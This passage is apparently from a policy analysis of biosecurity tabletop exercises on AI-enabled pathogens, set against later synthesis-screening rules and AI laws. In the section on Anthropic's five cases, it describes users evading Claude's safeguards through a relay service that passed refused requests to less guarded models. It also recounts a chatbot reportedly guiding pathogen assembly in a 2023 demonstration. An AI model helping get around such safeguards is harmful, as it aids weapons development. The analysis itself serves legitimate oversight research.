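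None of this establishes a cause, because the exercises differed in too many other ways. Pandemics and cyberattacks call for different responses whoever is to blame. Vaccines, for example, don't work against a rogue AI agent. The Johns Hopkins meeting included frontier developers and officials working on AI policy, while Robot Insurgency had mostly analysts and Munich had biosecurity experts. Two hours of role-play also leave less time for legal detail than a five-hour meeting on regulation. The exercises took place between 2023 and 2026, when both AI models and American policy changed a great deal.

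The accounts also differ in whose opinions they record. The most demanding measures came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and from Wasil and colleagues, writing on their own behalf, whereas the accounts of the RAND exercises try to summarise what participants said. An organiser with firm views can propose a detailed programme, but a group of participants may agree only on its least controversial parts. That difference alone could explain most of the pattern in the table.

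RAND could test the effect of framing by giving similar groups the same scenario about an AI-enabled pathogen and randomly assigning each group one of two openings. One would begin with patients in hospital and the other with an AI developer's warning that users had defeated its safeguards. Every group would then choose from the same list of policy responses, including surveillance, synthesis screening, compulsory testing and licensing. RAND would need many groups. Smith and colleagues already plan to run Robot Insurgency again with more carefully developed courses of action.

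## How far the exercises can predict a real response

No exercise can show how likely an AI-enabled attack is, because the organisers decide that one happens. A dozen invited participants also cannot show how a legislature would vote. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) argues that a wargame cannot prove a theory, because it involves too many variables and players may behave differently in real life.

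Exercises are better at revealing gaps, disagreements and neglected options than at predicting a real response. In NTI's 2020 exercise, for example, several company representatives were surprised to learn that nobody oversaw DNA synthesis internationally. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Lessons from the exercise* describes a later simulation, Catastrophic Contagion, in which a new epidemic mostly harmed children. Health leaders who had lived through COVID-19 still disagreed about whether to restrict travel or close schools. A single run can show that such a disagreement exists, but not how many officials take each side.

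*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes between games used to draw out experts' mental models of a problem and games used to find options outside the status quo. NTI's and RAND's exercises do some of both, and neither purpose requires an accurate forecast.

### Role-play as a forecast

The best evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from business and labour disputes. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a pay dispute between nurses and management and a fight between American football players and team owners over revenue. The role-players, mostly university students, each took one role, acted out the conflict in groups, and matched their decision to a list of possible outcomes. Other participants, including 21 game theorists, read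 the same material and predicted the decision without acting out the conflict. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred.

| Method | Correct forecasts, 2002 (six conflicts) | Correct forecasts, 2004 (eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 64% | 62% |
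| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 32% |

*Assessing Game Theory* (2012) notes that role-play improved accuracy in five of the six conflicts. In the nurses' dispute, 18 of the 22 groups chose the real settlement. Random guesses would have been right about 27% of the time in the first study.

These results support the exercises on AI and biology only indirectly. In five of Green's six conflicts, role-players represented every party, and a few people made the real decision. In Munich in 2025 and in RAND's exercises, the participants were all on the same side, facing a scripted virus. FP Analytics' 2024 simulation was closer to Green's method because pairs of players represented rival governments and an AI industry group.

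Military experience is another reason for caution. In *Professional Wargaming*, Curry (2020) finds that many professional wargames look badly mistaken in retrospect, and infers that games about future conflicts have similar flaws, though he still considers wargames invaluable.

### Pandemic exercises and COVID-19

In *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*, Stern counts dozens of pandemic exercises in the two decades before COVID-19. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* (2020) says the exercises predicted leaky travel bans, a scramble for vaccines and disputes between state and federal leaders. An excerpt of the article on Hot Air adds that they missed the shortage of diagnostic tests and did not anticipate leaders who would reject specialists' advice. The criticism about leaders is unfair to Clade X, in which the scripted president repeatedly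 overrode the players.

The most striking error came in 2019, when leading biosecurity researchers ranked the United States first among 195 countries for preparedness. It became one of the countries hardest hit by COVID-19. That ranking came from an index, though, and not from an exercise. Crimson Contagion, a government exercise held the same year, showed that the country was nowhere close to ready for a pandemic, according to Think Global Health. In the US health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the first three headings under key findings are legal authorities, funding and planning, all of which an exercise can check without predicting when a pandemic will come.

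The correct predictions are weaker evidence than they look. When dozens of exercises each list many weaknesses, some of them will match any pandemic.

Even a correct warning from an exercise may achieve little, as happened in Britain. *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* mentions three British exercises, two in 2016 and one in 2018, that found gaps in preparedness. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that exercises held after the SARS and MERS outbreaks had stressed protective equipment and testing. Heather Hallett, who chaired the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, said that "lessons that could and should have been learned were not learned". According to Civil Service World, the inquiry partly blamed turnover among ministers and civil servants, which led the government to forget past exercises.

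Michigan Public (2020) quotes McCown, who ran a series of influenza exercises, as saying that other national security issues drew US attention away from pandemics in the years after September 11.

Exercises can also lead officials to expect the wrong threat. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* suggests that years of rehearsing for influenza may have made officials expect influenza. A government that rehearsed only for engineered viruses might make a similar mistake.

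### Menus and guest lists

The organisers of NTI's 2025 exercise chose the six options offered to players. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) asks whether players who choose from a menu behave like players who can propose anything, but does not answer the question. It explains that a short menu is appealing because a game with more options needs more players to produce a statistically significant result.

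Green's role-players also chose from a menu, but that menu covered every possible outcome. NTI's left out licensing and liability, so the Munich participants' silence on licensing is less informative than their dislike of controls on training data.

The organisers also choose the participants, and NTI's 2025 participant list had nobody from a frontier AI developer. Organisers can reasonably reply that they invite the kind of people who would handle a real crisis, though it is less clear that such people think differently from everyone else.

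The political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Each experiment varied something, such as a detail in a story, and measured how much people's answers changed. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that the two groups reacted differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or about 12%.

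That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Guntermann and Lenz found that most of the changes had no detectable effect on either group. Among the 30 that significantly affected the elites, the groups differed in 19, or 63%. The 63% figure probably exaggerates the gap, because some of those 30 effects on elites will have looked large only by chance. When Guntermann and Lenz instead compared the answers of people who had not seen the experimental change, they found a strong correlation of 0.87 between elites and the public.

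A guest's interests may therefore matter more than their rank. Green describes earlier research in which people read the same file on a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgement. Those told to act for the complainant gave different answers from those told to act for the defendant. Executives from an AI company and a DNA company might disagree in the same way about who should pay for safeguards.

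Organisers could measure some of these effects. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China with 214 security experts in 48 teams. They randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew and China's response. Only China's response had a detectable effect on the experts' choices. A similar design could show whether participants treat an AI-made virus differently from a natural one.

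The same study tested whether language models could replace the experts. The models chose many of the same actions, but their simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious, and describing a player as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, so current models might do better, but until someone tests them, a chatbot is a poor substitute for an AI company executive who is absent from an exercise.

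### Voters, courts, lobbyists and opposition parties

The exercises' most serious limit in predicting laws on AI developers is that they leave out people who could block those laws. Participants can agree on a measure without having to win an election, defend it in court or overcome a company's lobbying.

Organisers can reasonably defend leaving political opposition out of an exercise about the first days of a crisis, when the executive makes many of the decisions and opponents have little time to organise. Experienced officials also know what Congress or a court is likely to resist. Exercises can include some opposition, as Dark Winter did by giving a governor a role.

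This answer is much weaker for a licensing law, which a legislature might debate for months. Many exercises also have a fixed plot. Reddie and colleagues note that players' first decisions in such games cannot change the next round, so their choices have limited consequences. A player who recommends withdrawing an AI model never has to deal with the company's lawsuit or with the hospitals that relied on the model.

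Elections can also undo a policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (August 2026) reports that President Trump ordered a 2024 policy on screening buyers of synthetic DNA to be revised by August 2025, and that the new version had still not appeared a year later. An exercise that keeps the same president throughout cannot capture such a reversal.

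### Reports by the host

The institution that runs an exercise usually decides which comments to publish and what to recommend. NTI, for example, recommended that governments support a forum it had founded. But these institutions often know the subject better than an outside reporter would, and some, including NTI and Johns Hopkins, state which recommendations are their own.

Unpublished reports are a further problem. Copper, Mayigane and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, studied 117 exercises that WHO supported between 2016 and 2019, but could obtain reports for only 56. The exercises without reports may have gone worse, or officials may not have sent in the paperwork. Each country also proposes and ranks its own recommendations, which gives officials a reason to act on the results but lets them choose which failings to emphasise.

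A think tank could answer much of this criticism by publishing the participants' anonymous votes on every option alongside its own recommendations. Readers could then see where the participants disagreed with the think tank.

### Is an AI-enabled attack plausible?

In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argued in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* that experts had reversed their view of AI and biological weapons. It contrasted the alarming warnings of 2023 with three later assessments. RAND found that the language models of the time did not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave people at most a mild advantage, and a commission set up by Congress found that language models did not significantly increase the risk. ITIF concluded that early proposals such as a ban on open-source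 language models would have held back innovation without addressing the main biosecurity concerns. It preferred biosecurity rules that apply regardless of the technology an attacker uses.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early 2024. It is now mainly of historical interest because the models studied are several generations old.

The best test of practical ability is a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026 and that Chan and colleagues included in their review. It found no significant benefit for novices using mid-2025 models. This is strong evidence against a large effect, but a trial of 153 people can miss a smaller one. For example, if half the participants had used a model and it had raised their success rate from 10% to 20%, the trial would have had only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

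Brent and McKelvey argued in December 2025 that existing models already increased the risk. They questioned three models released in 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on advanced laboratory work with a virus. As evidence that a determined person can acquire practical skills, they cited a Norwegian extremist who had done difficult chemical work to make explosives.

The two sources seem to disagree because Brent and McKelvey judged the quality of the models' advice, while the trial measured what people achieved with it. The age of the models cannot explain the disagreement, since the trial used newer ones. An extremist might also persist longer than a typical volunteer. Brent and McKelvey make a good case that the advice is available, but they do not show that many people could use it successfully.

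Developers have become more concerned about their own models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI determined in summer 2025 that its models were close to a "high" level of biological capability, which the company defines as a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm. The newspaper adds that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic have kept improving at advanced biological research. A developer can test models that nobody outside the company has seen, but it also has commercial reasons to advertise how capable they are. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biological safeguards on its most powerful model after researchers complained that they were too strict.

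The trial of novices has little bearing on NTI's 2025 scenario, in which the attackers were already experts. On present evidence, it is more plausible that AI could help such a group than that it could enable a beginner to make a virus, but even its usefulness to experts is unproven for a new human pathogen. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that "the ultimate fears are a ways out" and that there was still time to prepare.

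### Preferences under doubt

Participants in an exercise describe what they would do if an attack happened. Their answers can be useful even if an attack is unlikely, just as earthquake drills can be useful even though officials don't know when an earthquake will come.

The probability does matter when a government decides whether a measure is worth its cost. In simple terms, a measure is worthwhile if

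*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of an attack, *r* is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, *L* is the total harm, and *C* is the yearly cost, including lost research. Suppose that a safeguard would prevent a tenth of the 60 million deaths in NTI's 2025 scenario. If the yearly chance of such an attack is one in a thousand, the safeguard saves an average of 6,000 lives a year. If the chance is one in a million, it saves six.

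If two safeguards against the same attack cost about the same, the probability of that attack does not change which is better. Participants' preference for managed access over controls on training data can therefore be sound even if the threat is quite uncertain. Their willingness to accept a costly safeguard is less reliable, because they have just watched a fictional attack succeed. Doubt about the threat from AI matters least for disease surveillance, which also helps with natural outbreaks.

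Some doubts about a scenario affect which response is best, as in the dispute over how fast smallpox spreads. A scenario can also be so unconvincing that players stop taking it seriously. Reddie and colleagues warn that disengaged players may make careless choices.

### The missing staff

RAND's players receive options from fictional staffs, but the real White House biosecurity staff had shrunk by 2026. Three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the White House had built a biosecurity team of as many as 30 people by the end of President Biden's term. They and a fourth former official said the team shrank quickly after President Trump returned to office, and three of the four said that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. All four spoke anonymously, so their account is hard to check. Paul Friedrichs, who led the White House pandemic office under Biden, said publicly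 that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less well prepared.

That office lost all its staff, though the administration revived it in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. Two of the former officials said the National Security Council's health security unit had also closed. For a time, the White House relied on a changing group of employees, including a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-time worker from RAND.

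A White House official said that the administration was committed to addressing AI and biological risks and was strengthening Biden-era policy, but did not answer questions about staffing. Recent briefings on biological risks between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies are among the signs of renewed interest.

The cuts make some of the exercises' results less useful as forecasts. Players can recommend better surveillance or a playbook for dealing with AI companies, but someone in government has to know that the playbook exists and how to use it. Officials with little expertise would also depend more on what AI companies told them, as the players did in RAND's European exercises. RAND could test how much expertise matters by running Viral Uplift again with expert briefings for some groups and not others.

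## Which measures the exercises favoured, compared with the laws since passed

The table shows who would have been asked to act under the measures considered in the main biological exercises. "Offered" means that the organisers presented a measure to participants, "favoured" that participants supported it, "split" that they disagreed about it, and "recommended" that the organisers proposed it in their own name.

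| Exercise | Governments and health bodies | Laboratories and researchers | DNA synthesis firms | Makers of biological design tools | Frontier developers | Attackers and hostile states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Offered, favoured | | | | | Offered |
| Clade X, 2018 | Offered, recommended | Recommended | | | | |
| Event 201, 2019 | Recommended | | | | | |
| NTI, 2019 | Split, recommended | | | | | |
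| NTI, 2020 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | | | |
| NTI, 2021 | Favoured, recommended | Favoured, recommended | Favoured, recommended | | | |
| NTI, 2022 | Favoured, recommended | Recommended | | | | |
| FP Analytics, 2024 | Favoured, recommended | Favoured | Favoured, recommended | Split, recommended | Split, recommended | |
| NTI, 2025 | Offered, favoured, recommended | Offered, favoured | Favoured | Offered, favoured, recommended | | Offered, split |
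| Viral Uplift, published 2026 | Offered, favoured | | | Split | Split | Split |

FP Analytics did not separate the two kinds of AI company in its takeaways, so both AI columns have the same entry. Both columns also have the same entry for Viral Uplift, because its players argued about limits on AI models in general. Event 201's hosts also made requests of transport and media companies, which have no column here.

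Every exercise included at least one measure for governments, and participants favoured at least one for DNA companies in 2021, 2024 and 2025. The table lists no measure for frontier developers as "offered" or "favoured", and only one as "recommended", which is FP Analytics' general request that technology firms share what they know and help guard against the misuse of generative AI.

The stage at which an exercise ends may affect which measures its participants favour. Dark Winter, Clade X, Event 201 and NTI's first Munich exercise all ended while the disease was still spreading, long before a legislature would have held hearings. The third move of NTI's 2021 exercise covered research oversight, although cases were still climbing. FP Analytics set its second move at a summit on guardrails, when the pandemic was already slowing, and participants in NTI's 2025 exercise acted as a commission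 of inquiry when vaccination was about to start. These last two exercises came closest to showing the aftermath of the emergency, and produced the most discussion of what AI companies should do.

Both were about AI from the start, though, so the late stage may have had little to do with it. The 2021 exercise is a useful check because it had a late stage and no AI. Its participants used the time to discuss duties for research funders, company boards and DNA firms, which suggests that people turn to the source of a danger once they are no longer managing the outbreak. Viral Uplift's players had to manage the outbreak and deal with its source at the same time. None of these exercises asked anyone to draft a law or vote on one.

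### Synthesis screening in the United States

The exercises and American policy agree most closely on screening DNA orders. White House OSTP issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) to carry out an instruction in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life sciences grants were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that met the framework's conditions. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued a new national policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in his order.

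The new policy also works through federal grants, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes checks and penalties that the old one lacked. The 2024 framework relied on a patchwork of companies vouching for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and try to get past suppliers' defences. Suppliers must check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use on terms NIST has verified.

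Grant holders who break the rules can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

王 (2026) reports mixed reactions from American biosecurity experts in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST has much to do in a short time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy, but found some of its key terms vague and expected a heavy load for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. The government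 encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins.

The most serious gap, and the one NTI's title refers to, is that a private company, a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that screens nobody. The policy would not have covered KILL-9, the fake start-up in NTI's 2025 scenario. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient. NTI doubts that suppliers with only private customers will screen them.

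The policy does not fill the gap for AI developers either, and was not meant to. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the policy's duties fall on suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily" on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. It also explains that the July 2026 policy on high-risk research covers a dangerous experiment that began as a computer design, but does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models that could design new agents, unless an "entity of concern" such as a hostile country takes part.

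Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the National Institutes of Health, described the July policy in much the same terms. In a newspaper article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research, but he did not list software developers.

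### The open letter to Congress

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, executives and former officials sent Congress a letter asking it to make screening mandatory for everyone. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised the letter. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American DNA companies.

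In the full text, printed as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories call the evidence on present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and argue that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". They also want companies to record every order, so that investigators can trace a threat that the initial screening missed. They suggest that states could adopt requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines until Congress acts.

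AI executives were asking Congress to regulate another industry, though a cynical reading of this is partly unfair. In the same month, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic proposed requiring frontier developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The DNA companies were themselves asking to be placed under a duty.

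Participants in NTI's 2025 exercise in Munich wanted AI developers to govern themselves, following the model of the DNA industry's voluntary screening. Sixteen months later, leading companies in that industry were asking for a law to require screening. They have a commercial motive, since a law would impose the same costs on rivals that undercut them by skipping the checks, but critics had always pointed to such undercutting as a weakness of voluntary screening. If the DNA industry is the right precedent for AI, it now supports binding rules at least as well as self-governance.

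Congress has not acted, but two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to introduce the merged version as a new bill, because unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins. The merged law would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, and NIST would test screening software against a range of sequences, including AI-designed ones. Hayley Severance, who led the report on the 2025 exercise, co-wrote NTI's proposal.

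A statute would also be more durable than an executive policy, which the next president can rewrite. Its reach abroad is less certain. Gronvall objected that the November policy applies only inside the United States, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. FP Analytics had hoped for the same effect in 2024. That incentive would not affect foreign companies with no American customers.

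### What the law requires of AI developers

The United States has no broad federal AI law, so binding duties on developers have come from the states. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. These companies must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and release a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

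New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026, and it now closely resembles California's law. However, it will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns biological risks from frontier models.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Its preamble lists chemical and biological risks among these, including lower barriers to developing weapons. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories must all assess four kinds of risk, including chemical and biological ones. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict or recall a model, and can fine it up to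 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow its own published plan. A developer can therefore comply with much of the law by following a weak plan, although the public and its competitors can see how weak the plan is. Only the European law gives officials clear power to take a dangerous model off the market, and even a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

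These laws fill the column that the exercises left almost empty and largely miss the one to its left. California and the EU both use computing power to help decide which models face the strictest duties, and most biological design tools use far too little to qualify. Participants in NTI's 2025 exercise spent most of their time on the makers of those tools, who still face hardly any binding duties under these laws.

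The timing is evidence against the idea that the exercises helped bring about the laws. The EU's act was already in force when the Munich participants met in February 2025 and agreed that traditional regulation would be too slow, although its duties on general-purpose models did not apply until that August. California passed SB 53 before NTI published its report on the exercise. California also put duties on frontier developers into law before synthesis screening, and a general screening law is still pending in Congress. Someone who had read only the published accounts of the exercises would have expected screening to become law first and developer duties to come much later, if at all.

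That reader would have done better at the federal level. Bills on AI and biology in the last Congress mostly gave work to government agencies, such as writing standards for biological data or including AI in the next assessment of biological threats. The Congressional Research Service also describes voluntary steps by companies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework for managing several kinds of risk, including biological ones, and it has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

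### Incidents and demonstrations

Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 after the anthrax letters had killed five people. The laws on AI developers in California, New York and the EU followed no comparable event, and nobody had publicly identified an AI-enabled biological attack when lawmakers passed them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before chatbots were a public concern. California's SB 53 drew on a report by experts whom the governor had convened after vetoing a stricter bill.

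DNA screening is more closely connected to events. Hopkins lists biosecurity incidents among the sources of screening's political momentum, along with bipartisan support on national security grounds and support from the industry. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to a scientific demonstration in 2002, the chemical synthesis of poliovirus, after which private organisations began working to prevent misuse. By the mid-2000s they had developed screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily. The paper describes the later steps by government and industry as reactive.

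Demonstrations may move policy more than exercises do. In a 2023 demonstration, Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container of a dozen test tubes to a briefing in the office building next to the West Wing of the White House. According to RAND, the tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said that an AI chatbot had told him what he needed.

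In October of that year President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which dealt with both AI models and the screening of synthetic DNA. RAND states that the briefing "sent a powerful message to security officials", but it then mentions only later policies, America's AI Action Plan and Britain's 2025 defence review, and not the executive order. The only evidence linking the briefing to the order is their timing and subject matter, and many other people were warning the White House about AI that year. The briefing may well have helped, but the evidence does not show that the order would have been different without it.

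The test tubes showed that a chatbot could supply information, but not that someone without Casagrande's training could have used it. Brent and McKelvey's tests of chatbots' advice have the same limit.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending frontier developers' federal duty to report the results of safety tests. A few months later he brought back synthesis screening through an order of his own. Of the two measures, only synthesis screening survived the change of president, which gives some support to the exercises' habit of turning to biology first.

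I think demonstrations draw attention to a new source of danger better than exercises do, because something has actually happened in a laboratory or on a computer, while exercises are better at showing officials how unprepared they are. Neither has quickly produced binding rules. The poliovirus demonstration is now 24 years old, and American DNA companies still have no general legal duty to screen their orders.

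### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described activity that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This evidence came from neither a staged demonstration nor an attack. Five of the cases concerned biology. Three involved research on viruses and two involved toxins, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*.

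None of the users resembled KILL-9. They appear to have been working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. One wanted help with a grant application for research on a virus, a request the company's safeguards blocked in May 2026. Anthropic was worried because the application described the researchers as civilians although the work had links to a military research institute. Another user exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, over several weeks while planning research on bird flu. Anthropic judged that Claude had given this researcher only limited help, because the safeguards had blocked access to the most capable models.

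Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, since similar work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The New York Times that nobody openly asks for help in killing everybody, and called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic banned the accounts as a precaution.

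The grant application case poses problems for both sides of the argument about developer measures. Claude's safeguards blocked the request, but the user had reached Claude through an intermediary service that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed refused requests to other AI models with looser safeguards. After Anthropic and its partners took down the relay networks, the operator came back under new identities. One company's checks therefore did little more than send the user to other models. This strengthens the case for common rules for frontier developers, though such rules might not cover foreign or downloaded models.

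It also shows why managed access, the option participants in Munich favoured most, would be harder to run than they assumed. A system that requires an institution and a project description can still accept an applicant who names a real institution but gives a misleading description.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, understandably, withheld the biological techniques and the names of the institutions and countries. One critic on social media, quoted by The National (2026), complained that the media had repeated unverifiable claims. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*, notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. A company in that position has reasons to look both powerful and responsible, though Anthropic's admission that customers evaded its controls makes a promotional motive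 less likely.

Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities where it thought this appropriate. In November the Congressional Research Service mentioned the cases in its briefing and added that the users were scientists whom the company had not accused of intending harm. Senator Bernie Sanders, whom The National also quotes, was talking about AI companies in general. The screening policy of 5 November came after the disclosure, but the cases did not prompt it, because President Trump had ordered it sixteen months before they were disclosed.

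Under the new policy, when screening software flags a federally funded scientist's order, the screener must report it to federal authorities such as the FBI. A chatbot company seems to have no equivalent duty when the same scientist types in a suspicious request. California's law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but apart from a model deceiving its own developer, these are mostly events in which someone has already suffered harm, so blocked or limited misuse would not normally count. Anthropic's disclosure of its five cases therefore appears to have been voluntary.

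### A federal law for both biology and AI

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, contains the most ambitious proposal of 2026, which covers almost every column of the table. It proposes binding federal rules for AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. Developers would have to test a model for biological risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body, perhaps the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the testing standards.

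The same report proposes mandatory customer and sequence screening for synthetic DNA, and would require makers of benchtop machines to check who their customers are. Biosafety rules would apply to all laboratories, including those that run experiments for remote customers. A new federal office would oversee biological data and restrict access to the most sensitive sets, an idea that NTI's participants in 2025 mostly disliked. For disease surveillance, which Viral Uplift's players ranked first, the report proposes a national monitoring system and a trust fund that would release emergency money automatically.

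They argue for combining these measures because an attacker needs every step to work. If each safeguard makes failure more likely and a fast response reduces the damage, an attack becomes less attractive. They call this "deterrence by resilience". Like RAND's similar reasoning, it applies better to governments than to a group like KILL-9.

The report proposes milder liability rules than the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which after its 2023 meeting suggested strict liability for catastrophes. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues emphasise "safe harbours", which protect a company from some lawsuits if it has taken expected precautions, such as commissioning independent audits and testing its models' defences. They also propose tax credits, preference in government purchasing and priority access to federal testing facilities.

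A safe harbour is valuable to a company only if the company would otherwise have a real chance of losing in court. That chance may be small, because victims of a pandemic would have to show which model the attackers used and that its help made a difference, and the evidence might have disappeared along with the attackers. If so, companies would gain little from the protection, and safety would depend mostly on the binding duties. The incentives could still matter to smaller developers who need tax relief or access to testing more than protection from lawsuits.

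Several people who worked on the report have also been involved in the exercises. Ernest Moniz advised on the report and co-wrote the foreword to NTI's 2025 report. Beth Cameron, who ran NTI's first exercises and took part in the 2025 one, also contributed to the report, though mainly on attribution and global cooperation. They may not have agreed with every recommendation, but their involvement makes it less likely that binding rules for AI companies were absent from the Munich exercise because people in this field would not consider them. The list of six options is a more likely reason.

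Kaelber (2026) works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses move between species. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, he doubts that stronger safeguards on frontier models would prevent biological threats as they might prevent cyberattacks. He thinks the most important tools for biological design are not chatbots. He expects near-term threats to resemble natural outbreaks of known viruses, so he considers the ability to fight such outbreaks the cornerstone of defence.

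Kaelber's argument is a good one against relying only on rules for chatbot companies, but it is weaker against the Belfer Center's proposal, which also covers biological tools, laboratories and outbreaks. Anthropic's cases suggest that scientists doing sensitive work do use chatbots, though mostly for planning, analysis and writing. Kaelber also accepts that attackers would still need supplies they cannot make themselves, which is the reasoning behind synthesis screening.

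### Triggers agreed in advance

*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) focuses more on when to act. Raj Panjabi recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi told him to wait, because officials had already agreed that the threshold for an emergency was steady spread from person to person. Hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, and the president was not woken.

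He argues that AI has no such agreement. Under the voluntary accord that large AI companies have signed with the White House, the companies largely decide for themselves when a risk has become serious. He instead proposes three triggers, each linked to an action.

| Trigger | Paired action | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test AI models before release | AI developers and evaluators |
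| A customer orders an AI-generated dangerous sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools | Makers of design tools |
| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening | DNA companies, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

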